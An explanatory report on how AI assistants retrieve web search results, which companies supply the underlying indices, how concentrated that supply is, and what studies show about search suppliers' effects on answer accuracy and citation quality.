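# How dependence on a few web search indices shapes what AI models assert

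## How a model turns a web search into an answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can answer a question from what its language model learned in training, or it can search the web first and have the model write from the pages it finds. Searching depends on a web search index, a searchable record of web pages that automated programs have collected. Only a few companies maintain large indices, and several assistants may use the same one, so a single company's choices about which pages to store and which to rank first can alter many answers.

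An asserted belief is a claim that a deployed model states as true in its answer, whether or not the model has a corresponding inner state. The central question about dependence on search is when controlling which retrieved pages reach the model, and in what order, amounts to controlling what it asserts.

### Training and retrieval

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone. It is quick to use, but it goes out of date, and a user cannot trace a sentence back to the documents behind it. Retrieval-augmented generation finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model so that it answers from them. Google, which also calls this technique grounding, uses it for the AI answers in its search engine. Its ranking systems retrieve pages from the index, and a model writes a response with links to some of them.

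Searching for every question can be unnecessary, but a model that chooses when to search can give outdated answers. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on the capitals of 249 countries and territories. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an optional search tool, ran no searches and got every answer right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar searched every time and were no more accurate. But when given the query "ricky hatton cause of death" just after the British boxer had died, the same GPT-4o setup reported that he was alive. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had users vote between pairs of anonymous answers. A model without search did worse on questions that called for it, while adding search did little harm in ordinary chat.

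### From the question to the queries

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the Calder 40, a fictional space heater, is safe to leave on overnight. If the assistant searches the web, the question passes through seven stages.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who decides | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The question and the conversation so far | A search or a direct answer | The model, within the developer's settings; sometimes the user | Usually, whether a search took place |
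| Query writing | The question, sometimes with location and saved memories | One or more queries | The model | The queries, in some products |
| Retrieval | A query | Candidate pages from the index | The index owner, and publishers who admit or block crawlers | Nothing about missing pages |
| Ranking | The candidates | An ordered list | The search supplier | Rarely the full order, never the scores |
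| Snippets | The ordered list | Short extracts, up to a size limit | The supplier and the assistant's developer | Titles and links, seldom the text the model read |
| Opening pages | Links | Fuller page text, sometimes from a stored copy | The model, within the developer's limits | Sometimes, which pages it opened |
| Writing and citing | All the text that reached the model | An answer with citations | The model | The answer, its citations and sometimes further links |

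Claude normally searches the web for facts that change, including facts about products such as the heater, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers. It answers without searching when a request draws on established facts, mathematics or material already in the conversation. Developers can use their own instructions to change when Claude searches, and they can cap the number of searches. OpenAI's current interface for developers also lets the model decide whether to search, whereas its older search interface retrieves pages before every answer, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

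Models differ a good deal in how they decide whether to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, though it got 38 of 39 right when it did. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched more often when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent" (98–99%, compared with 77–82% without one). The comparison between products is rough, because each model saw each question once and the instructions differed by accident. Still, a user who adds "in 2026" to the heater question may trigger a search that the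 question alone would not, and an index can influence the answer only if the model searches.

ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question before sending it to a search supplier, the company that delivers the results. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After the first results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query about one drug. It can also use the user's location and saved memories to write the query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get results for vegan ones. Google's systems send several related queries at the same time, a method Google calls query fan-out. A question about a weedy lawn may produce separate searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. According to Anthropic,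 Claude typically needs one to three searches for a single fact and can run ten or more for a comparison.

For the heater, the model might write the queries "Calder 40 overnight safety" and "space heater left on while sleeping". If it never searches for "Calder 40 recall", a recall notice's ranking will depend on how well its other words match the queries the model did write.

### Crawling, indexing and ranking

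Google's search engine works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are programs that discover pages and download their text, images and video. During indexing, Google analyses that content, chooses the main version of any duplicated page, and stores the result. When a user enters a query, Google matches it with the stored pages and returns the most relevant, taking some account of the user's location and device. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page.

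Publishers also have some control over whether their pages appear in AI answers. To appear in ChatGPT's results, a site must allow OpenAI's crawler, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee placement even then. Google's AI answers can show a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, a short extract shown in search results.

A search engine can't compare a query closely with billions of pages, so it usually ranks them with a quick test first, then applies a more careful one to a few candidates. Keyword matching is the oldest quick test. The search engine keeps a list of pages for every word, like the index at the back of a book. A page scores higher the more often it contains the query's words, and rare words count for more. A standard weight for a word is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. In an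 index of a billion pages, with logarithms to base 10, a name like "Calder" that appears on 1,000 pages has a weight of 6, while a common word like "safe" that appears on 100 million pages has a weight of 1.

Embedding-based matching can find pages that use different words from the query. A neural network converts the query and each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The search engine looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, often by comparing the angles between them. A page on "portable radiators and fire risk at night" can match the heater question even though they share almost no words. Google tells website owners that its systems recognise synonyms and general meaning, so a page doesn't need to repeat a searcher's exact words.

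Reranking comes after these first passes. A slower model processes the query together with each of, say, a hundred candidates, then reorders them. It can move a page from eightieth place to first, but it cannot add one that the earlier passes missed.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a given assistant uses. Experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, relies on a system called FastSearch, which is faster than full Google ranking but returns poorer results. Google has not confirmed this, according to PPC Land's trade press article *AI Mode*.

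### What reaches the model

The ranked list may shrink again before the model reads it. OpenAI says developers who use its search tool can choose a low, medium or high amount of result text. Newer versions of Claude can write and run code that filters the results, so that the model reads only the text the code selects. Similarly, Miroyan and colleagues observed reasoning models reordering sources and discarding irrelevant ones in the intermediate steps they write out before answering.

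When extracts are not enough, the model can open a page. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can only open addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, another tool's output, or an earlier search or opened page. Anthropic introduced the restriction for security, because a model that could compose its own addresses might leak private data through them. As a result, the search results largely determine which pages Claude can read.

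A recall notice that is missing from the index cannot turn up later in the same search, because ranking orders only what retrieval found. If a search has no matches, Claude gets an empty list. The model could still find the notice if the user pastes in its address, a page the model opens links to it, or a second search supplier has it in a different index. OpenAI's tool also draws on live third-party feeds for sports, weather and finance, though these would not help with a heater recall. The model may also have learned about it in training, if the notice predates the training cutoff.

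Even when a model opens a page, it may get an old version. Anthropic warns that its web fetch tool stores copies of pages and may not return the latest one. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool* describes a developer asking Claude about limits in Slack, the workplace messaging app. Claude linked to the correct official page but kept giving limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while the live page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The developer thought the most likely cause was an old stored copy.

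### Five results for one question

Say the queries about the Calder 40 bring back these five pages, all of them invented.

| Rank | Page | Content of the extract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer's product page | Automatic shut-off "for all-night comfort" |
| 2 | Review site | Ran for eight hours without trouble |
| 3 | Safety regulator's recall notice | Some units overheat; owners should stop using them |
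| 4 | Home magazine | Among the ten best bedroom heaters |
| 5 | Fire service | Never leave a portable heater on while asleep |

If the assistant passes the first three extracts to the model, it receives two favourable pages and a recall notice. A careful assistant would then tell the user to switch the heater off and check whether the recall covers it. If the index owner removes the notice, the magazine moves up to third place and all three extracts are favourable. If the owner instead swaps the notice and the magazine in the ranking, the result is the same, even though the notice is still in the index.

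If the model has room for five extracts, it still sees the recall notice when the notice has been demoted, but not when it has been removed. The fire service's general advice is then the only caution left, and the model might advise against overnight use without mentioning that the heater can overheat. The model could have learned that general advice in training, even if the fire service's page were missing too, but not about a recall from last month.

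### Retrieved, used, cited and listed

When a model turns the pages it has read into an answer, disagreement among them can disappear. Kirsten and colleagues put questions with a yes, no or mixed answer to ordinary Google search and found that all ten top results agreed for only 16% of them. A generative system gives one answer to each question. That answer can also change when the same question is repeated. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of answers changed category within five minutes, even with randomness set to its minimum where the system allowed it. Asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered no and, five minutes later, yes. So if an assistant's answer changes after one page disappears, the missing page may not be the cause, and repeated runs are needed to find out.

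Four terms describe a page's part in an answer. A *retrieved* source is one that the search returned. A *used* source affected the answer. A *cited* source has a link attached to a particular claim, and a *listed* source appears near the answer without a link to any claim. The magazine's page on heaters could be retrieved and listed without being used.

Users and developers see only part of this process. OpenAI gives developers the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, while ChatGPT's Sources button shows both cited sources and "other relevant links". For Gemini, Google returns the search queries and citations, but its sample response doesn't list uncited results. Developers who use Claude get the title and address of each result, but the text is encrypted except for quotations of up to 150 characters. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound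 link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google has also begun to end many AI answers with a section called "explore new angles". A link in that section doesn't show that the page influenced the answer.

Citations are also weak evidence that a model used a page, because a cited page may not support the claim beside it. Users don't reliably penalise this. When Miroyan and colleagues checked citations against the cited pages, irrelevant citations were positively associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones were (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

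### Points of control

A point of control is a place in the system where one party's decision changes the answers of many assistants. The index is one, because an owner who removes or demotes a page changes the evidence for every assistant that relies on the index. By contrast, a publisher who blocks a crawler withdraws only its own pages, and a developer who lowers the limit on result text affects only one product. Assistants that share an index can still give different answers. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, and so show different links. A model's name does not identify the index it depends on. For example, OpenAI's models search through Bing when customers run them on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Microsoft's *Web search*.

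Controlling search results gives an index owner control over what a model asserts only under certain conditions. Leaving the Calder recall notice out of an index has no effect on a model that answers without searching, and little effect on one that gets the notice from a second index. The omission has the most effect on a model that searches, cannot get the notice elsewhere and learned nothing in training that would cast doubt on the favourable pages. Even then the model might hedge, and measuring how often it does requires experiments that change the search results and compare the answers.

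## Who supplies web search to AI assistants

An assistant's query may pass through several companies before it reaches an index. Index owners crawl the web and store its pages. Search resellers sell developers results that may come partly or wholly from another company's index. Some resellers are scrapers, which send a query to a search engine such as Google, copy the results page and sell its contents. An assistant's developer may buy results from any of these companies, own an index, or do both.

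There are fewer search indices than search services. According to Eylenburg's *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers* (2026), Google, Bing and Brave search their own indices, while DuckDuckGo, Startpage and Yahoo reuse other companies' results. If Google's index lacks the recall notice for the fictional Calder 40 heater, a scraper that copies Google's results can't supply it either.

The evidence linking suppliers to assistants varies in strength. A link is documented if either company has confirmed it or a court has found it, reported if it rests on journalism, and inferred if outsiders have deduced it from technical traces or company ownership.

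### Google

Google crawls trillions of pages, scores them, and tries to keep spam and other low-value pages out of its index, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). The court made this finding in its remedies decision in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Much of the sworn evidence about how AI companies obtain search results comes from the same case.

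Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president of Search, confirmed in testimony quoted by the US Department of Justice that Google's Gemini app draws on the company's web index through FastSearch, the system that DEJAN suspected was behind AI Mode. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents. Gemini's answer about the heater may therefore be based on different pages from those at the top of a Google search, even though both come from the same index.

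Other companies can use Google's search results through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. They receive information from the results but not the ranked results themselves, which Google withholds to protect its intellectual property. The Gemini app also gets parts of other Google features, such as the Knowledge Graph, that outside customers do not get.

The court found that Google also provides a search API for Meta's models under a partnership between the companies. Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (2025) instead lists Meta with OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity as companies that had to look elsewhere because Google would not share its index. The court's finding is the better evidence because it rests on sworn depositions, although an API that returns results is not the same as access to the index.

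### Microsoft and Web IQ

Bing has only about 4% of the search market, according to Fortune, but many AI companies turned to it because Microsoft was willing to sell access. Its small share still matters to them. Michael Schechter, Bing's vice-president of growth, testified that if Bing received few local queries, Copilot might be unable to write a good query about nearby pizza restaurants.

Microsoft closed its older public Bing API in August 2025 and introduced Web IQ, a set of search APIs for AI systems, in June 2026. Web IQ returns passages from the web but contains no language model, so the customer's own model writes the answer. *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ* (Baeke, 2026) describes a developer's experience with it. The developer had disliked the Bing API's replacements because they were tied to Microsoft's agent platform, but found that Web IQ worked with any model.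 One test search returned ten results in 318 milliseconds and cost 0.7 US cents.

Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* describes Web IQ, which builds on Bing's crawlers and index. Web IQ uses embeddings rather than keywords for its first pass and does finer matching later.

Microsoft's embedding models, a family named Harrier, convert a query *q* and a stored text *x* into embeddings *f*(*q*) and *f*(*x*). The system then scores how closely the two point in the same direction:

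*s*(*q*, *x*) = *f*(*q*) · *f*(*x*) / (‖*f*(*q*)‖ ‖*f*(*x*)‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths. Real embeddings have far more than two numbers, but suppose a query's is (3, 4) and a passage's is (4, 3). The top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (−4, 3) would score zero.

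Web IQ uses a system named DiskANN3 to search for approximate nearest neighbours. It links stored embeddings to others close by, and a search follows these links towards better matches, so it doesn't have to score most of the collection. Microsoft says that new content becomes searchable within a few milliseconds of being added to the index, without a full rebuild.

Web IQ then selects passages and adds their source and enough context for each to make sense on its own. Another layer interprets long or conversational requests, plans the searches and assembles the results to fit the model's input limit. Microsoft reported in June that 95% of requests finished in under 165 milliseconds.

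In this design, the embedding model and the index both control which pages a search can find. If Harrier gave the Calder 40 heater and the safer Calder 400 nearly the same embedding, pages about the Calder 400 might displace the Calder 40 recall notice from the candidates. Every customer that relied on the same first search could then miss the notice, even though Bing had indexed it.

The system's link to Microsoft's own Copilot is well documented, since the court also found that Microsoft bases some Copilot answers on Bing results. For ChatGPT, Microsoft's marketing makes a broader claim than its head of search, Jordi Ribas. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft releases Web IQ, powered by Bing* reports that Ribas said ChatGPT uses Web IQ for some of its web answers.

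Microsoft makes the broadest claim, that its "grounding layer" powers most of the world's major AI assistants. It names Copilot and ChatGPT but gives neither a full list nor each assistant's share of searches. Microsoft made the claim on the day it introduced Web IQ, but about a layer that was already in use, so the claim may also include customers of older services. It is evidence that many assistants use Bing's index, but not that most of their answers depend on it.

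Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced on November 17 that Web IQ had become available to all customers of the company's Azure cloud, though Microsoft excludes customers in China. Web IQ costs $7 per 1,000 web searches, and developers can include or exclude sources by name. For health questions, it ranks sources that it treats as credible above forums and blogs. This is probably a sensible default, but it applies one company's ranking decision across many products.

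### Brave, Perplexity and the scrapers

Brave makes a web browser and has its own search index. Brave (2026) puts the index at 40 billion pages and says it adds or refreshes more than 100 million a day, partly with data that browser users contribute anonymously. At 100 million a day, refreshing the whole index would take 400 days. If Brave visits fast-changing pages more often, it has to leave others for longer.

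Brave also says that its index is one of three large web indices in the West, along with Google's and Bing's, and that it supplies most of the ten leading language models. It says that some of these models use no other search index to support their answers, but does not name the models. Earlier, in late 2024, The Information reported that Brave sold access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere.

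Brave sells search, so it gains from presenting its rivals as few and unreliable. Its claim to offer the only large index that developers can buy access to through a reliable, independent API also predates the wider release of Web IQ. But Brave's claim to supply most leading models and Microsoft's claim about most major assistants can both be true. If both companies counted the same ten products and each supplied six, at least two would use both suppliers.

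Perplexity, an AI search company, is hard to place in one layer. Its executive Dmitry Shevelenko told the court that Perplexity runs a search, retrieves and ranks short extracts, and then has language models write an answer. A company can do all of that with search results bought from someone else. Perplexity also sells a search API and says it has its own index, but the size of that index would not show how often its answers still depend on Brave or another supplier.

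Scrapers let developers use Google's results without a contract with Google. Google sued one scraper, SerpApi, within months of the Bing API's closure. Brave presents the suit as a warning to anyone who builds on scraped results. Brave has an interest in saying so because it competes with scrapers, but their customers do rely on an index whose owner has not agreed to supply them.

### China and Russia

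Brave's count of three covers only the West. Baidu in China and Yandex in Russia run large search engines with their own indices, and each also has an AI assistant, Baidu's Ernie and Yandex's Alice. Each assistant most likely uses its parent company's index, but that is an inference from ownership.

The search suppliers of China's other assistants are harder to infer. Eylenburg lists DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Z.ai as products whose developers have their own language models, but a developer can have a model without having a web index. Microsoft doesn't sell Web IQ in China. These assistants may use results from Baidu, a reseller, their own indices or a mixture.

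### OpenAI's attempt to build an index

OpenAI is the clearest case of an AI company trying to depend less on outside search. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, testified about the effort in the Google case in April 2025. The court found that quality problems with outside suppliers' results had forced OpenAI to build its own index.

OpenAI had first tried to buy web search from Google. In July 2024 it told Google that having several partners, and Google's API in particular, would make for a better product, according to an email shown at the trial. Google declined in August, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors, Business Standard reported. Turley testified that OpenAI had no partnership with Google.

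OpenAI aimed to have ChatGPT answer 80% of queries from its own index. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem", in which a company with enough money can build an index that answers 80% of queries in the short to medium term, but the other 20% are much harder. They include many long-tail queries, which are rare or unique and often need an obscure source. Turley explained that OpenAI may not know an uncommon source exists.

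OpenAI had not reached 80% when Turley testified, and Business Standard reported that it was still years away. Turley also estimated that a bit more than half of what people want to do in ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries. Turley expected it would take five years to know clearly whether OpenAI's goal was achievable, according to testimony quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025).

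Turley said that buying another company's results would help OpenAI immediately, while data from Google's index would help it build its own index over time. He also worried that some publishers might block OpenAI's crawler before the product was good enough to reward them, because ChatGPT sent them far less traffic than Google did. OpenAI stood to gain from this testimony, because the government was asking the court to make Google share its data. But much of what Turley said was an admission of OpenAI's weaknesses, and DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, also described the 80–20 problem.

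### What ChatGPT's traffic reveals

Newer evidence about ChatGPT's suppliers comes from Peec AI, which sells software for monitoring brands in AI answers. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki examined data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers. From May 21 to July 21, 2026, the data included a field named "result_source", whose value was Labrador, Bright, Oxylabs or SERP. Rudzki identifies Labrador as OpenAI's own index, with separate sections for general web pages, news, PDFs, shopping and other material. Oxylabs is a scraping company that supplies Google's results, and "Bright" is very probably Bright Data, which does the same. "SERP" is the usual abbreviation for a search engine results page and appears to mark a third scraping service.

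Peec counts at least eight outside suppliers for ChatGPT's web search, including scrapers, Web IQ, the review sites Yelp and TripAdvisor, and two unidentified feeds. These are not eight independent indices, because two of the scrapers take results from Google and one of the unidentified feeds leads to Google Maps. A page that Google removes could therefore disappear from several of ChatGPT's sources at once.

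Rudzki's colleague Malte Landwehr tested ChatGPT's connection with Google. Landwehr chose a website that received no visitors from search and, on certain days, asked only ChatGPT about it. Google's reporting tool for website owners showed a spike for the site on those days. This suggests that asking ChatGPT about the site led to Google searches, but the test covered only one site and didn't show whether OpenAI or a scraper ran the searches.

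Other traces point to OpenAI's own index. In mid-August, an experiment labelled "prefer-index-over-serp-v3" affected 8% of chats, and Rudzki found other experiments on shopping results. A second colleague, Metehan Yesilyurt, published a test site with a billion pages to see how much of it OpenAI would collect. By early September, OpenAI's crawler had fetched 6 million pages and was making 35,000 requests an hour. Fetching on that scale suggests OpenAI is storing the pages, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT answers from the stored copies.

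First-hand sources support some of these claims. The court record confirms that OpenAI was building an index, and OpenAI's job advertisements seek engineers for indexing systems that handle exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Microsoft confirms the link to Web IQ. The evidence for scraped Google results is weaker. Turley's statement that OpenAI and Google had no partnership is consistent with an indirect route but doesn't prove there was one, and labels in network traffic can be old, misleading or limited to an experiment.

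Comparing citations does not reliably show who supplies an assistant's search results. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test of whether Google's results or OpenAI's own developer API could stand in for ChatGPT's citations. Both matched ChatGPT's citations more often by site than by exact page. Two indices can contain the same well-known site, so a shared site is weak evidence of who supplied the result.

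The links for the main assistants look like this:

| Assistant | Index behind its results | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Documented in sworn testimony |
| Copilot | Bing, including through Web IQ | Documented by Microsoft and the court |
| Meta AI | Google | Documented by the court in 2025 |
| Meta AI | Brave | Reported in late 2024 |
| Perplexity | Brave | Reported in late 2024 |
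| ChatGPT | Bing, through Web IQ | Documented by Microsoft for some answers |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Existence documented; current use inferred by Peec AI |
| ChatGPT | Google, through scrapers | Inferred by Peec AI |
| Ernie | Baidu | Inferred from ownership |
| Alice | Yandex | Inferred from ownership |

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), an economic measure unrelated to search indices, is the sum of the squared market shares of all the suppliers in a market:

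HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With shares in per cent, the HHI is 10,000 if one company supplies everything and 10,000/*n* if *n* companies have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight than small ones.

Suppose four companies deliver 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the searches that assistants make. If each has its own index, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650. If the two smallest instead resell the largest one's results, customers still see four suppliers, but one index supplies 70% of searches and another supplies 30%. The HHI of the indices is then 4,900 + 900 = 5,800, which is more concentrated than a market with two equal suppliers (5,000). If the largest index dropped the heater recall, 50% of searches could not find it with four separate indices, compared with 70% under the reselling arrangement.

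Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the real market, because the published figures mostly measure how much people use assistants, not how many searches each supplier handles. Google estimated that on March 28, 2025, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Gemini about 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. By those figures, ChatGPT had about 71% of the six assistants' total.

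Even a perfect count of the questions put to each assistant would not show who supplied the searches. Some questions trigger no search, while others trigger ten. An assistant may also send one query to several suppliers and use results from only one. How ChatGPT's searches are divided between OpenAI's index, Bing and Google is unknown, and the division could change the HHI by thousands of points. If searches followed the same shares as questions, ChatGPT would add about 5,000 points to the HHI with one index that supplied no other assistant, or about 1,250 with four such indices supplying equal shares.

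The HHI also wouldn't reflect the protection that comes from checking two indices for the same question, because it assigns each search to one supplier. An assistant that checks both can find a page that one of them lacks.

### Is the supply concentrated?

New indices reduce dependence on the largest owners. OpenAI already uses its own, if Peec is right about Labrador, and Meta was crawling and indexing the web by late 2024, according to The Information. Neeva, an earlier and much smaller competitor to Google's search engine, answered a little over 60% of its queries from its own systems by 2022 and expected to reach 80% or 90%, a witness testified in *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2023). Despite this progress, Neeva closed its search engine in 2023.

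Brave counts three large Western indices, and other evidence also points to a concentrated supply. OpenAI has plenty of money and one of the world's most popular assistants, yet it was still combining its index with outside results in 2026. Some apparent alternatives rely on Google or Bing. However, the evidence does not suggest that any single company could remove a page from every assistant.

AI assistants probably depend most on a few indices when questions are obscure. A new index covers common subjects first, and many sites carry the same facts about them, so an assistant loses little if the index omits one page. But Google and Bing may be the only indices that include a recall notice for an unpopular heater, so OpenAI could reach its 80% goal and still depend on them to answer a question about that recall.

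## How far search results determine what a model says

Researchers can measure how much a search supplier affects an assistant's answers by changing the supplier and repeating the same questions, with the model and its instructions kept fixed. A new supplier can change which questions the model gets right even when its overall score barely changes. The effect depends on what the model learned in training, how much of the search results it reads, and whether the pages agree.

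### One agent, three suppliers

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, tested an agent, a system in which a model can search and open pages several times before it answers. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got its search results from one of three search APIs, Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl. The experiment did not establish whose indices Tavily and Firecrawl use, so the three APIs may not use three different indices.

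The test used 100 questions from a set of 254. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, wrote the questions so that a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it. One question is how many times the singer Blake Shelton won the American version of the singing contest *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and 2023.

The agent wrote its own queries and received up to ten results per search, each with a title, a URL and a snippet. It opened every page through the same page-reading service, regardless of which supplier had found it. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged whether each result contained enough evidence for the correct answer.

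| For the 100 questions | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with supporting evidence only after it opened a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Questions with a snippet that contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
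| Average length of the search results per question, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |

The scores are close, but 100 questions are too few to prove that the suppliers are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine fewer correct answers to nine more.

Brave's results supported the correct answer for nearly twice as many questions before the agent opened a page. Differences in the agent's queries don't explain this. For 74 questions, the agent began with the same query whichever supplier it had. The first results contained supporting evidence for 20 of those questions with Brave, 10 with Tavily and 7 with Firecrawl. But Brave supplied about three times as much text as Firecrawl, so longer snippets may account for some of its lead.

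Similar scores can also hide different answers. Brave and Tavily each led to 25 correct answers, but the agent answered only 14 questions correctly with both. A developer who switched from one to the other would see the same score, even though 11 answers had changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The agent answered 10 questions correctly with all three suppliers, 12 with exactly two, 22 with exactly one and 56 with none.

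Some of these changes may be due to chance. Selvam and Ghosh ran each question once per supplier and finished with one supplier before starting the next. Kirsten and colleagues had found that up to 27% of a system's answers changed category within five minutes with no change of supplier. Repeated runs with each supplier would show how many of the 22 differences between Brave and Tavily exceed this ordinary variation.

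The agent also got some answers right without clear support in the search results. With Firecrawl, it answered 26 questions correctly, but Kimi-K2.6 found a supporting result for only 19, so at least seven correct answers had none. The agent may have combined facts from several pages or relied on what the model learned in training.

Good evidence did not guarantee a correct answer either. One of Brave's snippets listed the five seasons that Blake Shelton won in the relevant period, while others gave his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening a page, and it gave the same wrong answer with the other two suppliers.

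### GPT-5.4 with and without OpenAI's search

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found much larger differences between suppliers. Their test, TREKBENCH, has 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three earlier sets, including SealQA. They tried several kinds of search with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

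| Search | GPT-5.4, % correct | Qwen3.8-27B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Anthropic's search for Claude | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

GPT-5.4 did far better with OpenAI's search results than with any others. Qwen did best with Anthropic's, and only two points better with OpenAI's than with Tavily's.

These conditions differed in how the models accessed search as well as in the results. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's search through the tool built into OpenAI's own system, but it used Tavily and DuckDuckGo through external tools. It reached Anthropic's search by sending requests to a second model, which ran the search and returned a list of results. Qwen reached OpenAI's search in the same way. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 to work with its own tool. The 29-point gap between OpenAI's search and Tavily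 therefore reflects the combined effect of the results, the interface and possibly the model's training.

GPT-5.4 got 70 questions right without search and 59 with Tavily, but this apparent loss comes from 31 questions in a set called InfoDeepSeek, on which its correct answers fell from 17 to 6. On the other 113 questions, it got 53 right in both conditions. Outdated reference answers probably didn't cause the drop, because GPT-5.4 got 24 of the 31 right with OpenAI's search.

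On TREKBENCH's 64 SealQA questions, GPT-5.4 got 19 right without search and 20 with Tavily. Selvam and Ghosh did not test their agent without search in the three-supplier experiment, so knowledge from training may account for many of the agent's 25 or 26 correct answers.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the stage where each answer went wrong. They first gave the model only the documents that contained the correct answer, to test whether it could interpret them. If it could, they put the other documents back to see whether these distracted it. For GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's search, 88.9% of the failures they reviewed involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved poor queries or missing evidence. Some failures involved both kinds of problem. Missing evidence might matter more with a weaker search provider.

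Other pages in the search results can make a model less accurate even when the correct page is present. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the documents with the answer. Its score fell to 64.6% when outdated pages were added, and to 55.6% when the added pages were a mix of outdated ones and ones that answered a slightly different question. A search supplier can therefore affect an answer by changing which other pages the model reads, even if it still returns the best one.

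### What CITETRACE's 88–96% measures

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of citations instead of the accuracy of answers in *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The resulting dataset, CITETRACE, contains 112,000 responses.

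The researchers scored 761,495 citations on three scales from 1 to 5, using GPT-4o mini to classify the pages and compare them with the answers. Alignment measures how well a page's purpose fits the question. Suitability measures how credible that type of source is on the subject, so a personal blog scores lower on medicine than on cooking. Fidelity measures how well the page supports the sentence that cites it.

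No provider did well on everything. Citations from OpenAI's models failed on suitability less often than those from Anthropic's (11.7% compared with 31.3%), but failed on fidelity more often (43.8% compared with 12.9%).

Seo and colleagues report that differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in the ten models' average citation-quality scores. They infer that search infrastructure affects quality more than model capability does. But most of the variation in quality is between citations by the same model, which these percentages leave out.

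For suitability, the sum of squared differences is 44,370 between providers and 1,823 between models from the same provider. Differences between providers therefore account for 96.1% of the two combined (44,370 / 46,193). The total variation among individual citations, calculated from the published standard deviation, is about 1,133,000, and differences between providers account for 3.9% of it.

| Scale | Provider's share of differences between models | Provider's share of variation among all citations |
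|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| Suitability | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Fidelity | 88.3% | 6.7% |

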